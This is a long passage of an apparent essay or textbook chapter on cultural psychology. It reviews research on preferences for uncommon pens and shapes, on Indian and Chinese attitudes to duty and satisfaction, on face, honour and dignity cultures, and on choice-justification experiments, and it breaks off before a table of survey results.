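Kim and Markus began with abstract figures, each made of nine small shapes. *What Do We See in a Tilted Square?* (Kim and Sherman, 2008) describes the task, in which people rank the shapes in each figure from favourite to least favourite. In 16 of the 30 figures, eight shapes are identical and one is different, such as a tilted square among straight ones. The other figures have two to four odd shapes, which makes the purpose of the task harder to guess. In the 1999 studies, European Americans liked the odd shape better than the identical ones, and East Asians liked it less.

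Kim and Sherman later gave the task to 52 European American and 49 Asian American students. The students scored the odd shape from 1 to 9, with 9 for a favourite, so someone who didn't care would average 5. The European Americans averaged 5.36 and the Asian Americans 4.39. Tastes varied so much within each group that a randomly chosen European American would like the odd shape more than a randomly chosen Asian American only about 62% of the time.

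According to *Self Concept and Culture*, a textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges, the researchers in the pen study asked travellers in a waiting area at San Francisco airport to fill out a short questionnaire, then offered them a choice of one of five pens as a thank-you gift. Three or four of the pens were one colour and the rest were another, but all wrote in black. Among the European Americans, 74% chose the uncommon colour, compared with 24% of the East Asians.

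A traveller who grabbed a pen without looking would get an uncommon colour 20% of the time if there was one such pen, and 40% if there were two. East Asians chose an uncommon colour 24% of the time, which is not far from what we would expect if they had no preference. The choices are therefore good evidence that European Americans preferred the uncommon colour, but much weaker evidence that East Asians preferred the common one.

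Kim and Markus also compared magazine advertisements. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Conformity* quotes the American slogan "Choose your own view!" and the Korean slogan "Seven out of 10 people use this product". These slogans show what advertisers thought would sell, but not why it would. A Korean reader might like having what everyone else has, or might reason that seven out of ten people are unlikely to be wrong about a product.

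Kim and Markus explained all these results by what standing out means in each culture. In America, being unique suggests freedom and independence, whereas in East Asia, going along with others suggests connection and harmony. People come to like what their culture treats as good. Kim and Markus open with the example of someone ordering a decaffeinated cappuccino with nonfat milk. In San Francisco, this person can feel good about such a particular taste, and the waiter brings the drink without comment. In Seoul, the same order may feel strange. Other people there may think the customer doesn't get along with the group, and the waiter may be annoyed.

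The customer in Seoul may order a regular coffee because they wouldn't enjoy an unusual drink, or because they want one but don't want to annoy the waiter. Kim and Markus emphasised the first explanation.

### A much smaller difference

The original pen study had only 56 participants. *Selecting the special or choosing the common?* (Otterbring, Bhatnagar and Folwarczny, 2022) repeated it online with 499 people born in the United States and 230 born in China. Participants read a description of four orange pens and one green one and said which they would select. Of the Americans, 62.5% chose the green pen, as did 50% of the Chinese. The difference was in the same direction as before, but the correlation between country and choice was 0.12, compared with 0.52 in 1999.

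Suppose you had to guess which pen each person took, in a group with equal numbers of European Americans and East Asians. If you guessed the uncommon colour for the European Americans and the common one for the East Asians, you would be right 75% of the time on the 1999 figures and about 56% of the time on the 2022 figures. On the 2022 figures, you would do just as well by guessing the uncommon colour for everybody, so knowing a person's background would not improve your guesses.

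The Americans' choices had not reliably changed since 1999, but the Chinese chose the uncommon colour much more often than the East Asians had. Otterbring and colleagues suggest that economic growth and global media have spread Western values to China. But the two groups are hard to compare. The textbook describes the East Asians at the airport as Asian Americans with parents born in China. The later participants answered in English, and only 96 of the 230 had Chinese nationality. They were also choosing among imaginary pens that nobody else was waiting for.

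### Who else wants the pen?

In *Preferences Versus Strategies as Explanations for Culture-Specific Behavior*, Yamagishi, Hashimoto and Schug (2008) asked 55 students in Japan and 50 in the United States to imagine choosing a pen in four situations. Each time there were four pens of one colour and one of another. In the first situation, the students could take a pen as thanks for answering a survey, and were not told whether anyone else would be choosing. In the second, they were the first of five people to choose. In the third, they were the last of the five, but all five pens were still there. In the fourth, they were buying a pen in a shop.

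| Share taking the uncommon pen | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing said about other choosers | 70% | 53% |
| First of five to choose | 47% | 45% |
| Last of five to choose | 72% | 71% |

The results for the shop were almost the same as for choosing last. So the Japanese and the Americans differed only when it was unclear whether their choice would affect anyone. In that case, the Japanese chose much as they did when choosing first, and the Americans much as they did when choosing last.

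Every student saw the situations in the same order, which might have prompted them to change their answers. Yamagishi and colleagues therefore gave another 53 Japanese students only one situation each. Of those choosing first, 38% took the uncommon pen, compared with 63% of those choosing last.

The evidence that Japanese and American tastes are the same is less solid. With about 50 students in each country, the study could easily have missed a real difference of up to about 17 percentage points among the last choosers, which is more than the whole 12.5-point difference in the 2022 replication.

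Yamagishi and colleagues also gave real pens to 654 Japanese students who were taking part in 12 other experiments. The students took the uncommon pen more often when they were alone in a booth than when an experimenter held out the pens. They took it less often if they had just played a game in which other players could see what they did. These effects were small, and the 12 experiments may have differed in other ways. In one comparison, with the experimenter present, 35% of the Japanese students took the uncommon pen, compared with 63% of 30 students at Stanford. Picking at random would have given 20%, so even these Japanese students seem somewhat drawn to the unusual colour.

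The clearest evidence comes from an experiment with real pens in *Beliefs and preferences in cultural agents and cultural game players* by Hashimoto, Li and Yamagishi (2011). Two Japanese students sat in a waiting room with three other people, who were secretly working for the researchers. The experimenter passed round a cup of five pens, one of them in an uncommon colour, for everyone to use and keep. The student nearest the door chose first. The three helpers then took the four remaining pens, so the experimenter had to fetch a new cup for the last student. The new cup held the same mixture of colours, so the last student had no reason to think the uncommon colour was the popular one.

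Only 2 of the 30 first choosers (7%) took the uncommon pen, compared with 15 of the 31 last choosers (48%). Picking at random would again have given 20%. The last choosers picked in front of everyone else, so if the first choosers had mainly been worried about looking different, the last choosers should have been worried too. The students seem to have been more concerned about taking something that others might want than about looking different.

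### Why be careful about a pen?

Hashimoto and colleagues connect this behaviour with *enryo*, the Japanese practice of holding back from what one wants to seem modest and avoid offending others. Yamagishi and colleagues call it a default strategy, meaning a rule that people follow without thinking unless the situation clearly makes it unnecessary. They think Japanese people hold back until they know it is safe to take what they want, while Americans take what they want until they see a reason to hold back.

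They explain this difference by how easily people can replace the relationships they lose. In a society where most groups are closed to outsiders, someone whose friends or colleagues turn against them may have no other group to join. Holding back unnecessarily means missing out on a slightly nicer pen, but offending people could do them much more harm, so it makes sense to be careful when in doubt.

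In an invented example, everybody values the uncommon pen at 1 more than a common one. Someone who gives offence loses 50 in a society where relationships are hard to replace and 5 in one where they are easy to replace. People take the uncommon pen if the chance of giving offence multiplied by this loss is less than 1.

| Situation | Chance of giving offence | Expected cost, hard to replace | Expected cost, easy to replace |
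|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing first | 50% | 25 | 2.5 |
| Unclear | 10% | 5 | 0.5 |
| Choosing last | 0% | 0 | 0 |

People in both societies leave the uncommon pen when they choose first and take it when they choose last. They all like the pen equally and differ only when the situation is unclear, much as the Japanese and American students did. Real people don't make this calculation when choosing a pen, which is why Yamagishi and colleagues describe a habit instead.

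This caution can also sustain itself. If most people shun those who don't cooperate with the group, everyone has a reason to cooperate, even if many privately dislike the arrangement and wrongly believe that others approve of it.

Hashimoto and colleagues give two other examples. Suzuki and Yamagishi found that more than two-thirds of Japanese participants who took a fake intelligence test said they had done worse than average. When the researchers offered a bonus for judging correctly, more than two-thirds said they had done better than average, so their modesty seems to have been partly good manners. The second example shows that Americans have defaults too. Dov Cohen and colleagues found that Americans who grew up in the South did not personally favour aggression more than Northerners did, but behaved more aggressively so as not to seem cowardly.

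### Could holding back be what people want?

The experiments show only that many Japanese people like the uncommon pen when taking it affects nobody. This doesn't establish Hashimoto and colleagues' claim that someone who practises *enryo* gives up what they want. A student could like that pen best and still prefer to leave it for somebody else. Markus and Kitayama wrote that people in Japan respect self-restraint as mature, and a student who shares that view may not feel that they have lost much. They would have a relational preference, like Ana, who is glad to do what her family hopes for. A student who leaves the pen only for fear of seeming greedy would be more like Ben.

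This reply is more plausible because the Americans, too, took the uncommon pen less often when they imagined choosing first. Few people would say that an American who leaves the last slice of cake for a guest is giving in to social pressure, and it would be odd to assume this about a Japanese person who does the same.

However, there is some evidence that worry plays a part. Hashimoto and colleagues had 106 residents of Sapporo, with an average age of 47, choose a pen with only a receptionist watching, then fill in questionnaires about caution towards others and about feeling judged, which included items such as "I have often felt that strangers were looking at me critically". Those who had taken a common colour scored about two-thirds of a standard deviation higher on caution and about half a standard deviation higher on feeling judged than those who had taken an uncommon one. The two groups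 did not reliably differ in their scores for independence or interdependence. These results fit Ben better than Ana, but none of the questionnaires measured consideration for others directly, so some people could have left the uncommon pen out of kindness without the results showing it.

The rankings of the abstract figures are harder to explain as a precaution, because ranking a tilted square first doesn't take it away from anybody. Participants might have worried about what the researchers would think of their rankings, but that explanation seems strained. In Kim and Sherman's data, people who liked the odd shapes also tended to say that they liked standing out (a correlation of 0.39). So there is probably a modest cultural difference in taste, although the pens are a poor measure of it.

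Taste and precaution may not be entirely separate. Kim and Sherman also gave the figures to 56 women living in a homeless shelter in New York, who gave the odd shape an average score of 6.57, compared with 5.00 from 27 female college students. In earlier interviews, women at the shelter had stressed their independence, which the researchers thought was a useful attitude for people who couldn't count on others for support. If relying on themselves can lead people to like things that stand out, then years of being careful not to offend could lead them to really like going along with others. Hashimoto and colleagues accept that people internalise some of their culture's values, and that the same person can follow those values in one situation and act strategically in another.

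Researchers could test whether people like Ana or people like Ben are more common by letting one person choose a pen first, in secret, while four others wait for whatever is left. Ben would take the uncommon pen unless he felt too guilty, and Ana would leave it for somebody else. Hashimoto and colleagues' last choosers were in the opposite position, since everyone could see what they took but nobody lost anything by it.

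## Does doing one's duty feel satisfying in India?

Leaving the nicest pen for somebody else is a small sacrifice. A duty to one's family can take up years, so it is a harder test of whether people want to do what others expect of them. The American psychologist Joan Miller has spent much of her career comparing how Americans and Hindu Indians think about such duties. She argues that many Hindu Indians see responsibilities to family and friends as moral duties but also find them natural and fulfilling, while Americans more often see them as personal decisions.

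According to a summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, one of her early grants started from the hypothesis that Indians would see people's own inclinations as satisfied through their social obligations, while Americans would see them as constrained by those obligations. If that is right, Ana, who wants to do what her family hopes for, would be a fairly typical Indian student. But people can believe they have a duty without enjoying doing it, as most do with paying bills, so the hypothesis needs evidence about feelings as well as morality.

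### When helping is nobody else's business

The evidence about morality came first. Miller, Bersoff and Harwood (1990), in *Perceptions of social responsibilities in India and in the United States*, told 400 Indian and American adults and children about someone who failed to help a person in need. The need was life-threatening, moderately serious or minor. A third of the participants heard about parents failing to help their children, a third about someone failing to help a best friend, and a third about someone failing to help a stranger. The researchers wanted to know whether participants saw helping as a moral obligation or as one's own business.

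Indians tended to see a moral obligation in all nine combinations. Americans tended to see one in only four:

| Need | Parent and child | Best friends | Strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-threatening | Moral | Moral | Moral |
| Moderately serious | Moral | Personal | Personal |
| Minor | Personal | Personal | Personal |

So Americans did recognise duties to help, including duties to strangers, but thought these duties applied in fewer situations than Indians did. An American who won't do a small favour for a friend may seem unfriendly, but on this view others aren't entitled to condemn the refusal.

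Other studies found the same difference when helping required a much greater sacrifice. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Cultural Issues In Helping* describes a study by Baron and Miller (2000) in which Indian students were more likely than American students to say that donating bone marrow to save a life is morally required. The Americans more often said the decision was up to the donor. Miller and Bersoff (1992) studied conflicts between justice and duties to friends and family. In one of their stories, a man can get his best friend's wedding rings to the ceremony only by taking a stranger's train ticket. Indians were more likely than Americans to put the friend first.

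Savani and colleagues cited a 1998 study by Miller and Bersoff in which Indians felt obliged to help people whether or not they liked them. This finding makes it harder to infer preference from duty. An American who helps only the relatives she likes is presumably doing what she wants. An Indian who would also help relatives she dislikes might be glad to help them all or might find helping some of them a chore, and her duty alone doesn't show which. J. Yang, a Taiwanese researcher who studies conflicts of obligation, writes that self-interest, justice and care for others conflict throughout everyone's life.

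The 1990 study also provides little evidence about the medical student. It covered what parents owe their children but not what grown children owe their parents, and it didn't cover anything like a career, where the person with the duty has to live with the result for decades.

### Does an expectation spoil the help?

If a man drives his friend to the airport, you may assume that he wanted to. If you then learn that the friend had once done the same for him and expected the favour back, you may be less sure, because the expectation is enough to explain what he did. Psychologists call this discounting. Miller and Bersoff (1994) found that Americans discounted in this way when they judged that someone who returned a favour had less desire to help than someone who helped spontaneously. Indians thought that both had wanted to help about equally.

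Neither habit of judgement is reliable for individuals. An American observer who discounts dutiful behaviour as evidence of what a person wants will tend to think Ana is like Ben, who obeys his family only to avoid the consequences. An Indian observer who doesn't discount it will tend to overlook Ben's reluctance.

In *Culture and the Role of Choice in Agency*, Miller, Das and Chakravarthy (2011) had Indian and American adults consider helping friends and relatives, both when others strongly expected it and when they hardly expected it. Americans associated strongly expected help with less satisfaction and less sense of choice than help that was hardly expected, while Indians associated about the same satisfaction and choice with both. Indians who gave duty as a stronger reason for helping also tended to report more satisfaction and more choice, which was not true of the Americans.

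The ratings of choice count against the idea that Indians cheerfully put up with their duties. People who felt trapped and made the best of it might well report satisfaction, but they would be less likely to say they had chosen to help. In the terms of self-determination theory, these participants seem to have endorsed what they were doing.

Miller, Goyal and Wice (2017), in *A Cultural Psychology of Agency*, similarly summarise the programme as showing that Americans find acting autonomously more satisfying than fulfilling social expectations, while Indians find both highly satisfying. *I Felt a Strong Obligation to Help*, a conference poster by Romens, Tuan and colleagues (2019), reports something similar in people's descriptions of giving support to others. Indians were more aware of feeling obliged than European Americans were, but obligation was associated with a negative tone only among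 the European Americans.

Children may learn these attitudes early. *Culture and the development of views of agency* (Goyal, Wice and colleagues, 2019) compared American and Indian storybooks. In the American books, but not the Indian ones, characters showed negative emotions more often when they did what others expected than when they acted spontaneously. In an experiment with 120 parents, American parents saw social expectations as incompatible with a person's agency, while Indian parents saw the two as compatible. After giving similar stories to 224 children aged seven and ten, the researchers concluded that children interpret their culture's messages rather than just absorbing them.

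### Chinese and Japanese comparisons

Miller's participants were Indian, but Emma Buchtel and colleagues (2018) found a related pattern among Chinese people in *A Sense of Obligation*. In their first study, of over 500 people, Westerners thought less well of someone who acted out of obligation than of someone who acted because they wanted to. Chinese participants distinguished less between the two. The researchers then asked people about obligations in their everyday lives, partly through daily diaries. Compared with Westerners, Chinese participants reported more overlap between what they wanted to do and what they felt obliged to do, and more positive emotions when they felt obliged.

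Buchtel and colleagues attribute this to Confucian role ethics, in which people become good by doing well in their roles as a child, parent or friend. In a later commentary, *The joy of obligation*, Buchtel (2020) argues that Confucian culture adds to the satisfaction of meeting one's obligations, rather than just making them less unpleasant.

The diaries are better evidence than stories about imaginary people because they concern what participants had actually done. In them, wanting to do something went with positive emotions in both groups, so the Chinese participants also cared about their own wishes. They felt better about obligation than Westerners did, apparently in part because their obligations conflicted less often with their wishes.

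That overlap could have several causes. Someone might want to visit her grandmother because it is her duty, or she might have wanted to visit anyway. She might also have arranged her life so that she has few duties she dislikes. The expectation itself gives her something she wants only in the first case.

Gherghel and Nastas (2021) compared how people experience helping after a request with how they experience helping spontaneously. People in Japan reported a smaller difference between the two than people in Romania or the United States did. A simple contrast between collectivistic and individualistic countries doesn't easily explain this, since Hofstede's index classes Romania as collectivistic. Hindu ideas of duty can't explain the Japanese result either, so whatever makes expected help feel like spontaneous help probably has more than one source.

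### Equally satisfying is not more satisfying

Miller's results fit a relational preference less well than they first appear to. Ana values medicine more when her family expects it, so she should be more satisfied when she meets an expectation than when she does the same thing unprompted. But the Indian participants reported about the same satisfaction in both cases.

People who simply cared about the friend or relative would give that answer, because they would be glad to have helped whether or not anybody had expected it. In that case, the expectation would neither override their preference nor satisfy one.

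A relational preference could still exist without showing in the results. Helping unprompted may bring its own pleasure, such as that of surprising a friend, which makes up for the missing satisfaction of doing what someone hoped for. If satisfaction ratings were high in both cases, the scale may have left little room for expectations to raise them. Indian participants may also have assumed an expectation even where the story played it down. In the 1990 study, Indians tended to think that people ought to help even strangers with minor needs, so a story in which nobody much expects a man to help his brother may have seemed odd to them.

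The correlation between duty and satisfaction gives more support to Miller's hypothesis. If Indians enjoyed helping only for the sake of the person in need, those with a stronger sense of duty would have no particular reason to be more satisfied. But the correlation could also arise because people who like their relatives feel both more dutiful towards them and happier to help.

### How a good son is supposed to feel

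Participants may also answer as they think a good person would. An Indian participant who believes that a good son is glad to help his father has a reason to say that the son in a story is glad, and that he would be too. Researchers could overcome Japanese participants' modesty about a test by paying them for accuracy, but they can't pay for accurate reports of satisfaction because they have no independent way to check them.

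Americans also have a norm to live up to. If they believe real kindness is spontaneous, a woman who was happy to drive her sister to the airport may rate her satisfaction lower than it was because her sister had asked. The cultural difference in satisfaction could therefore be smaller than the difference in ratings, even if the Indians' answers are accurate.

Children's answers give some reason for doubt. PsyPost's *Being asked to help dampens the joy of doing good* reports a study in which children in five countries judged characters in stories. Indian children, like those in Germany, the United States and Japan, thought characters were less willing to share, and less satisfied with sharing, when others had asked them to, and gave similar answers about helping. Only the children in Ecuador rated requested and spontaneous sharing equally.

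The researchers suggest that the four groups who disliked requests shared higher social status, more urban lives and similar parenting values. According to PsyPost, they also found that the effect might depend on how far children had internalised the norm of helping and sharing. But city life and schooling can't be the whole explanation, because the Indian adults studied are mostly urban and educated too, and they gave the opposite answer. Perhaps the Indian children had not yet internalised the norm, and would come to enjoy helping out of duty as they grew up.

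A request may also differ from a standing duty. Markus and Kitayama's imaginary host was supposed to notice what Tomio liked without being told. Where people hold that ideal, a helper who has to be asked could already have fallen short. A child might then enjoy sharing as a good friend should, but still feel a little ashamed that the friend had to ask.

Norms about how to answer questions have less effect on evidence about what people do at work, though this evidence has other problems. LibreTexts describes Perlow and Weeks's (2002) comparison of software engineers in similar jobs in India and the United States. The Americans tended to treat requests for help as unwanted interruptions, while the Indians saw them as chances to learn. The Indians were more willing to help, but more to build their own skills than out of duty. Markus (2016) cites research in which Indian employees' decisions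 to leave a job depended more on their connections with colleagues, while Americans' decisions depended more on how well the job suited them. Staying because of colleagues could reflect a preference for those relationships, but it could also be a way to avoid the negative consequences of leaving them.

### The days when people fall short

Studies of satisfaction usually ask how people feel after doing their duty. They leave out the times when people don't do it, although the expectation affects people then too. Someone who would gain a lot by meeting an expectation may still be worse off for having it if they regularly fail to meet it.

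*Failing Others' Expectations* (2026) studied such failures through daily diaries from the United States and China. The further people fell short of what they thought others expected, the worse they felt, particularly in guilt and depression. Guilt did not reliably differ between the two countries. Americans reported more depression, especially when they had fallen far short, while Chinese participants tended to be more willing to change their behaviour. On this evidence, others' expectations are a burden in both countries, though people in China may cope with them somewhat better.

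People can feel this kind of guilt without being like Ben. Miller and Indian colleagues have questioned the common assumption in psychology that the more guilt people associate with a duty, the less satisfaction they can get from it. They argue that people may feel both in cultures that see less opposition between individuals and society. For example, a daughter who loves cooking for her father might also feel terrible if she forgets. A researcher who measured only her guilt would wrongly conclude that she cooks under pressure. This is another reason to doubt an index that subtracts guilt from endorsement.

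Family duties seem to both help and burden adolescents in China. *Family obligation and Chinese adolescents' wellbeing* (2026) describes them as "double-edged". They can bring families together and give adolescents emotional support, and long-term studies have linked a stronger sense of obligation to fewer depressive symptoms. But the effect depends on how adolescents experience and manage their responsibilities.

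### Agency within a role

Miller argues that acting from a role can involve a keen sense of agency, though Western readers may suspect that someone who acts from duty is letting other people run her life. A daughter who takes charge of her father's medical care has to decide which doctor to trust, when to overrule him and what to tell her brothers. She may feel very much in control as she carries out a duty she didn't choose. Savani and colleagues drew on Miller's work to suggest that choosing by preference may matter less to Indians' experience of agency than to North Americans'.

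The ratings of choice in the 2011 study support this reply, as do the views of Indian parents who saw expectations and agency as compatible. However, agency is different from preference. Someone who acts from what Sen called commitment has plenty of agency but may still be giving something up. A daughter could care for her father wholeheartedly and still wish that he had never fallen ill, or that her brothers did their share.

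### Who has the duties

The Hindu idea of *dharma*, roughly the right way for a person to live, traditionally assigns people different duties depending on their caste, stage of life and gender. Bhangaokar and Kapadia (2009) interviewed 30 people of varying occupations and social status in the city of Vadodara for *At The Interface of 'Dharma' and 'Karma'*. The interviewees understood *dharma* mainly as fulfilling the responsibilities of one's role, but their ideas about it varied with their gender, stage of life and socioeconomic status.

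Social class also affects how Indians reason about autonomy. In *Moral reasoning among children in India*, Pandya, Jensen and Bhangaokar (2023) studied 144 children. They found that older children used more Indian concepts of duty than younger ones did, and that children from better-off families appealed to individual autonomy more than those from poorer families. A sample of educated city-dwellers may therefore understate how much other Indians think in terms of duty. It may also overstate how satisfying duty is, because educated people with money can hire help and refuse the worst tasks. People at the bottom of a caste or family hierarchy are less able to avoid such tasks, and some object to the duties others assign them.

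A family's average rating can hide one member's dissatisfaction with her duties. Suppose four people rate their enjoyment of their duties 6 out of 7, while the daughter-in-law, who does half of the family's hours of work, rates hers 2. The family's average is 5.2, which looks like contentment, but the average rating per hour of work is only 4.

Daughters-in-law in India often care for their husbands' ageing parents. Muskaan Khanka's master's thesis reports interviews with eight of them, who said caregiving was present everywhere in their lives. They were teaching their children to respect and look after older people, but said they would accept care from their children only if they really needed it. They wanted the next generation to be free to choose whether to give it.

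Eight women are too few to represent India, and their answers may also follow a norm, since parents in many places like to say they won't be a burden. A woman can also be glad she looked after her mother-in-law and still think nobody should have to. But these women could have recommended the duty to people they love, and they chose to recommend only the care.

Migration gives some people a chance to see a duty from outside. In *Navigating identity and migration* (2026), Indian women living in the Netherlands described being dependable and putting up with difficulties as part of who they were, even when this limited them. One said she had to get rid of the feeling that "you need to earn your keep". While living in India, she might have sincerely told a researcher that working hard for others was important to her. But Dutch colleagues who discouraged extra effort were also setting an expectation,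 so her change of mind doesn't prove that her earlier view was less her own.

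## When does self-worth depend on what others think?

The Indian woman in the Netherlands who had to get rid of the feeling that she must earn her keep had thought her worth depended on being useful to others. For someone who feels this way, defying an expectation does more than upset the family. A student who believes that children who disappoint their parents are worth less as people also loses some self-respect by giving up medicine.

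In *Within- and between-culture variation*, Leung and Cohen (2011) describe three "cultural logics", which are sets of ideas about where a person's worth comes from. In a dignity culture, everyone has equal worth and nobody can take it away. In a face culture, other people grant worth to those who do what their position in a hierarchy requires. In an honour culture, people have to claim worth for themselves and get others to recognise the claim.

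Psychologists usually describe the northern United States and north-western Europe as dignity cultures and East Asia as a face culture. They group the Middle East, the Mediterranean, Latin America and the American South together as honour cultures, although Kitayama and colleagues think that Arabs and Latin Americans have different forms of interdependence. In *Are Mediterranean Societies “Cultures of Honor?”*, Vignoles, Kirchner-Häusler and colleagues (2024) summarise a common explanation of how honour became important. Where people lived off herds and the law was weak, a thief could ruin a family overnight, so a reputation for toughness was useful.

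### A public insult

Suppose a classmate stands up in a lecture and falsely accuses a medical student of cheating in an exam. In a dignity culture, the student may be furious but knows that the accusation doesn't make them a worse person. They can deny it, ask the university to investigate and go back to taking notes.

In a face culture, the student loses face as soon as the others hear the accusation, even if some of them doubt it. The student can't get it back alone, because only other people can grant it. Shouting at the accuser would disturb the group and look arrogant. The student will probably stay calm and hope that the lecturer, who ranks above both of them, tells the accuser off.

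Staying calm when accused could make things worse in an honour culture, where others may take silence for weakness or guilt. According to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, even a false accusation can damage a person's reputation in these cultures, and people retaliate to restore it, especially if the accusation concerns their morals. In Turkey, where Cross and Uskul (2022) have done much of their research on honour, people react more strongly to being called dishonest than to being called incompetent, compared with people in the northern United States. The accused person's relatives share the disgrace, so a brother may feel he has to respond too.

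### People who reject their culture's ideals

Not everyone accepts the logic of the culture they live in. Leung and Cohen ran two experiments with people from all three kinds of culture and looked at whether they endorsed violence to defend honour and whether they saw worth as inalienable or conferred by others. The type of person who was most honest and helpful in one culture was the least so in another.

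This makes sense if the same attitude goes with different ideals in different cultures. A man from an honour culture who thinks he must answer every insult may also think he must repay every favour and keep every promise, since all of these are ways of settling what he owes. A man with the same belief in a dignity culture has departed from one local ideal, and might care less about the others too.

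People who care about their reputation may tend to be less sincere than others in one country but more sincere in another, so caring about reputation is not a reliable sign of insincerity.

Caring about face can also mean more than one thing within a single country. Kim and Jang, in *“Chemyeon,” the Korean Face*, found that face had a social and a personal side. Koreans more concerned with the social side tended to see themselves as less independent, and those more concerned with the personal side as more independent. A Korean student who says she would lose face by dropping out of medical school might therefore mean that the neighbours would talk, or that she would have failed by her own standards.

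### Seeing oneself from outside

In a 2010 article quoted in Cognition and Culture's *The self in ‘face’ and ‘dignity’ cultures*, Young-Hoon Kim, Dov Cohen and Wing-Tung Au wrote that everybody learns about themselves partly from their own knowledge and partly from other people's judgements. Kim and Cohen suspected that people in face cultures rely more on other people's judgements.

In one set of experiments, Asian Americans and white Americans were asked to think about having many or few friends, or about having done many or few things wrong. Some also considered how other people would see this. Asian Americans who thought about having many friends rated their lives as more worthwhile than those who thought about having few, but only if they also considered other people's view. Among white Americans, the number of friends they thought about mattered most when they weren't asked to consider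 other people.

Kim, Cohen and Au then compared people in Hong Kong and the United States in three experiments. The participants in Hong Kong absorbed their peers' assessments into their private views of themselves, particularly when the assessment was public, meaning that everyone knew it and knew that the others knew it too. The Americans ignored their peers' assessments, whether they were flattering or critical and whether or not the peers were qualified to judge.

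The Hong Kong participants seem to have absorbed other people's opinions into how they saw themselves. A student whose parents have always described her as the future doctor of the family may see herself that way even when she is alone, in which case their expectation has affected what she wants as well as what she does. But the Americans may have been meeting an expectation too, because people in a dignity culture are supposed not to let others define them, and ignoring a well-qualified judge takes some determination.

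### Liking what one has chosen

A student who chooses medicine to please her parents may tell a researcher two years later that she loves it. She might have come to love it anyway, or she might have talked herself into it. Psychologists have studied the second possibility for decades as an effect of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions and attitudes conflict. Many now think this discomfort comes from a threat to people's view of themselves as sensible and decent.

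A difficult choice can produce dissonance because the rejected option had good points and the chosen one has faults. People can reduce this dissonance by deciding that they like the chosen option more than they did before, and the rejected one less. To measure this, researchers have people rate several things, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. If the second ratings favour the chosen option more than the first did, researchers infer that people have justified their choice.

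In *Culture, Dissonance, and Self-Affirmation*, Heine and Lehman asked 66 Canadians and 64 young Japanese people living in Vancouver to choose the ten CDs they would most like to own from a list of 40. Participants marked how much they thought they would like each one on a 118 mm line and ranked all ten. An experimenter then apologised that stocks were low and offered them a choice between two CDs, usually the ones they had ranked fifth and sixth. A few minutes later, they rated all ten again.

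Some participants also got fake results from a personality test just before choosing. The results covered qualities that Japanese culture values, such as loyalty, modesty and patience. They placed participants in one group above 85% of their compatriots, and those in another above only 25%.

Among Canadians who got no results, the gap between their ratings of the two CDs grew by 9.2 mm in favour of the one they had chosen. It grew by 15.8 mm among those with bad results and did not grow reliably among those with good ones, perhaps because praise had made it unnecessary to defend their choice. The Japanese participants showed no reliable change in any group, even though they felt at least as bad as the Canadians about poor results and were more inclined to believe them.

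Heine and Lehman's explanation is that, for someone with an independent self, a bad choice suggests poor judgement, which is part of who they are. For someone with an interdependent self, picking the wrong CD has little to do with the relationships and roles that matter to them. They mention a real person similar to Tomio, the Japanese psychiatrist Takeo Doi, who did not care at all which drink he got when his American hosts offered him coffee or tea.

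Japanese people can also experience dissonance, however. In a 1980 experiment by Sakai and Ando, a roll of the dice decided what electric shocks participants would get. Japanese participants who rolled the dice themselves reported less pain than those for whom an experimenter rolled. Heine and Lehman suspected that Japanese people would also show dissonance if a choice threatened their relationships, such as freely choosing not to help their parents.

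Two later groups of researchers tested versions of this idea. In *Is There Any "Free" Choice?*, Kitayama, Snibbe and colleagues (2004) ran four experiments in which they cued some participants to think about other people when they chose. Three experiments used a questionnaire that reminded participants of people who mattered to them, and the fourth used drawings of faces. Japanese participants justified their choices only with these cues, while European Americans did so with or without them. The researchers concluded that Americans justify a choice to remove doubts about their own competence, while Japanese people do so to remove doubts about what others think of them.

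Hoshino-Browne and colleagues (2005) varied who would receive the chosen item. European Canadians justified their choices more when they had chosen for themselves, and Asian Canadians more when they had chosen for a friend. In a second experiment, Japanese participants also justified choices for a friend more than choices for themselves. In a third, Asian Canadians justified their choices less after affirming values that connected them with other people, just as the Canadians choosing CDs had after being praised.

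These experiments suggest that when Japanese people defend their self-worth, they are often defending how others see them. The drawings of faces are the best evidence for this, because picking the wrong CD can't harm a drawing. Choosing for a friend is more ambiguous, because a woman who picks a dull present may worry about looking thoughtless but may also feel sorry for her friend.

### A flaw in the dissonance experiments

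The gap between two ratings can grow even if people don't justify their choices to themselves. Suppose a woman's true liking for two CDs is 70 mm and 60 mm on the rating line, but she is in a hurry and marks both at 65. She takes the first one home, then rates them more carefully, at 70 and 60. The gap has grown by 10 mm in favour of her choice, although her taste hasn't changed. Errors in the other direction don't cancel this out, because the researchers choose two CDs with similar ratings to offer, and people tend to take the one they really like better.

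M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen demonstrated the problem in 2010 by having some participants rank a set of items twice before choosing between two of them. The second ranking still tended to shift in favour of the item they later chose, so the shift can't have come from justifying a choice already made.

The flaw doesn't fully explain the results of the Vancouver experiment. Careless ratings should have affected Canadians with good and bad test results equally, but the gap grew reliably more after bad results. With only about 20 people in each group, this evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive.

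It creates a bigger problem for the comparison between cultures. If Japanese people choose by taste less often, careless ratings will produce a smaller gap in Japan, and a researcher will wrongly conclude that Japanese people justify their choices less. Drawn faces might also widen the gap just by bringing Japanese people's choices closer to their tastes, as drawn eyes did in the 2017 experiment with Japanese students. Heine and Lehman checked how many people took the CD they had rated higher and found no reliable difference (59% of the Japanese and 52% of the Canadians), but that is a weak test when both CDs had similar ratings.

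Later researchers corrected the flaw by comparing ordinary choices with choices that people made only after the second rating. Keise Izuma and colleagues (2010) did this in Japan and still found that people liked foods less after rejecting them. A 2021 meta-analysis by Enisman and colleagues also found that choosing changes preferences, so the effect seems to be real. Izuma's participants showed it without choosing for a friend or answering a questionnaire about other people. This is some evidence against the claim that Japanese people justify choices only with others in mind, though being watched by researchers while in a brain scanner may have been enough to make participants think of others.

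People come to like what they choose, so the medical student's later enthusiasm is poor evidence that she wanted to study medicine when she applied. She may still be better off for having come to enjoy medicine rather than resent it, but she might have come to love music in the same way.

### Honour and face in fourteen societies

Most of these experiments compared two groups and assumed that each had the logic researchers expected. Vignoles and colleagues tested this assumption by surveying 2,942 students in 11 societies. The students rated how much they agreed with statements such as "People should be very humble to maintain good relationships" (face) and "People should not allow others to insult their family" (honour). They then rated how much most people in their society would agree.

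The table compares each region with the average of all five, which is 0. A negative number means less agreement than average, not disagreement. "Society" is what students thought most people believed, and "self" is what they themselves believed.
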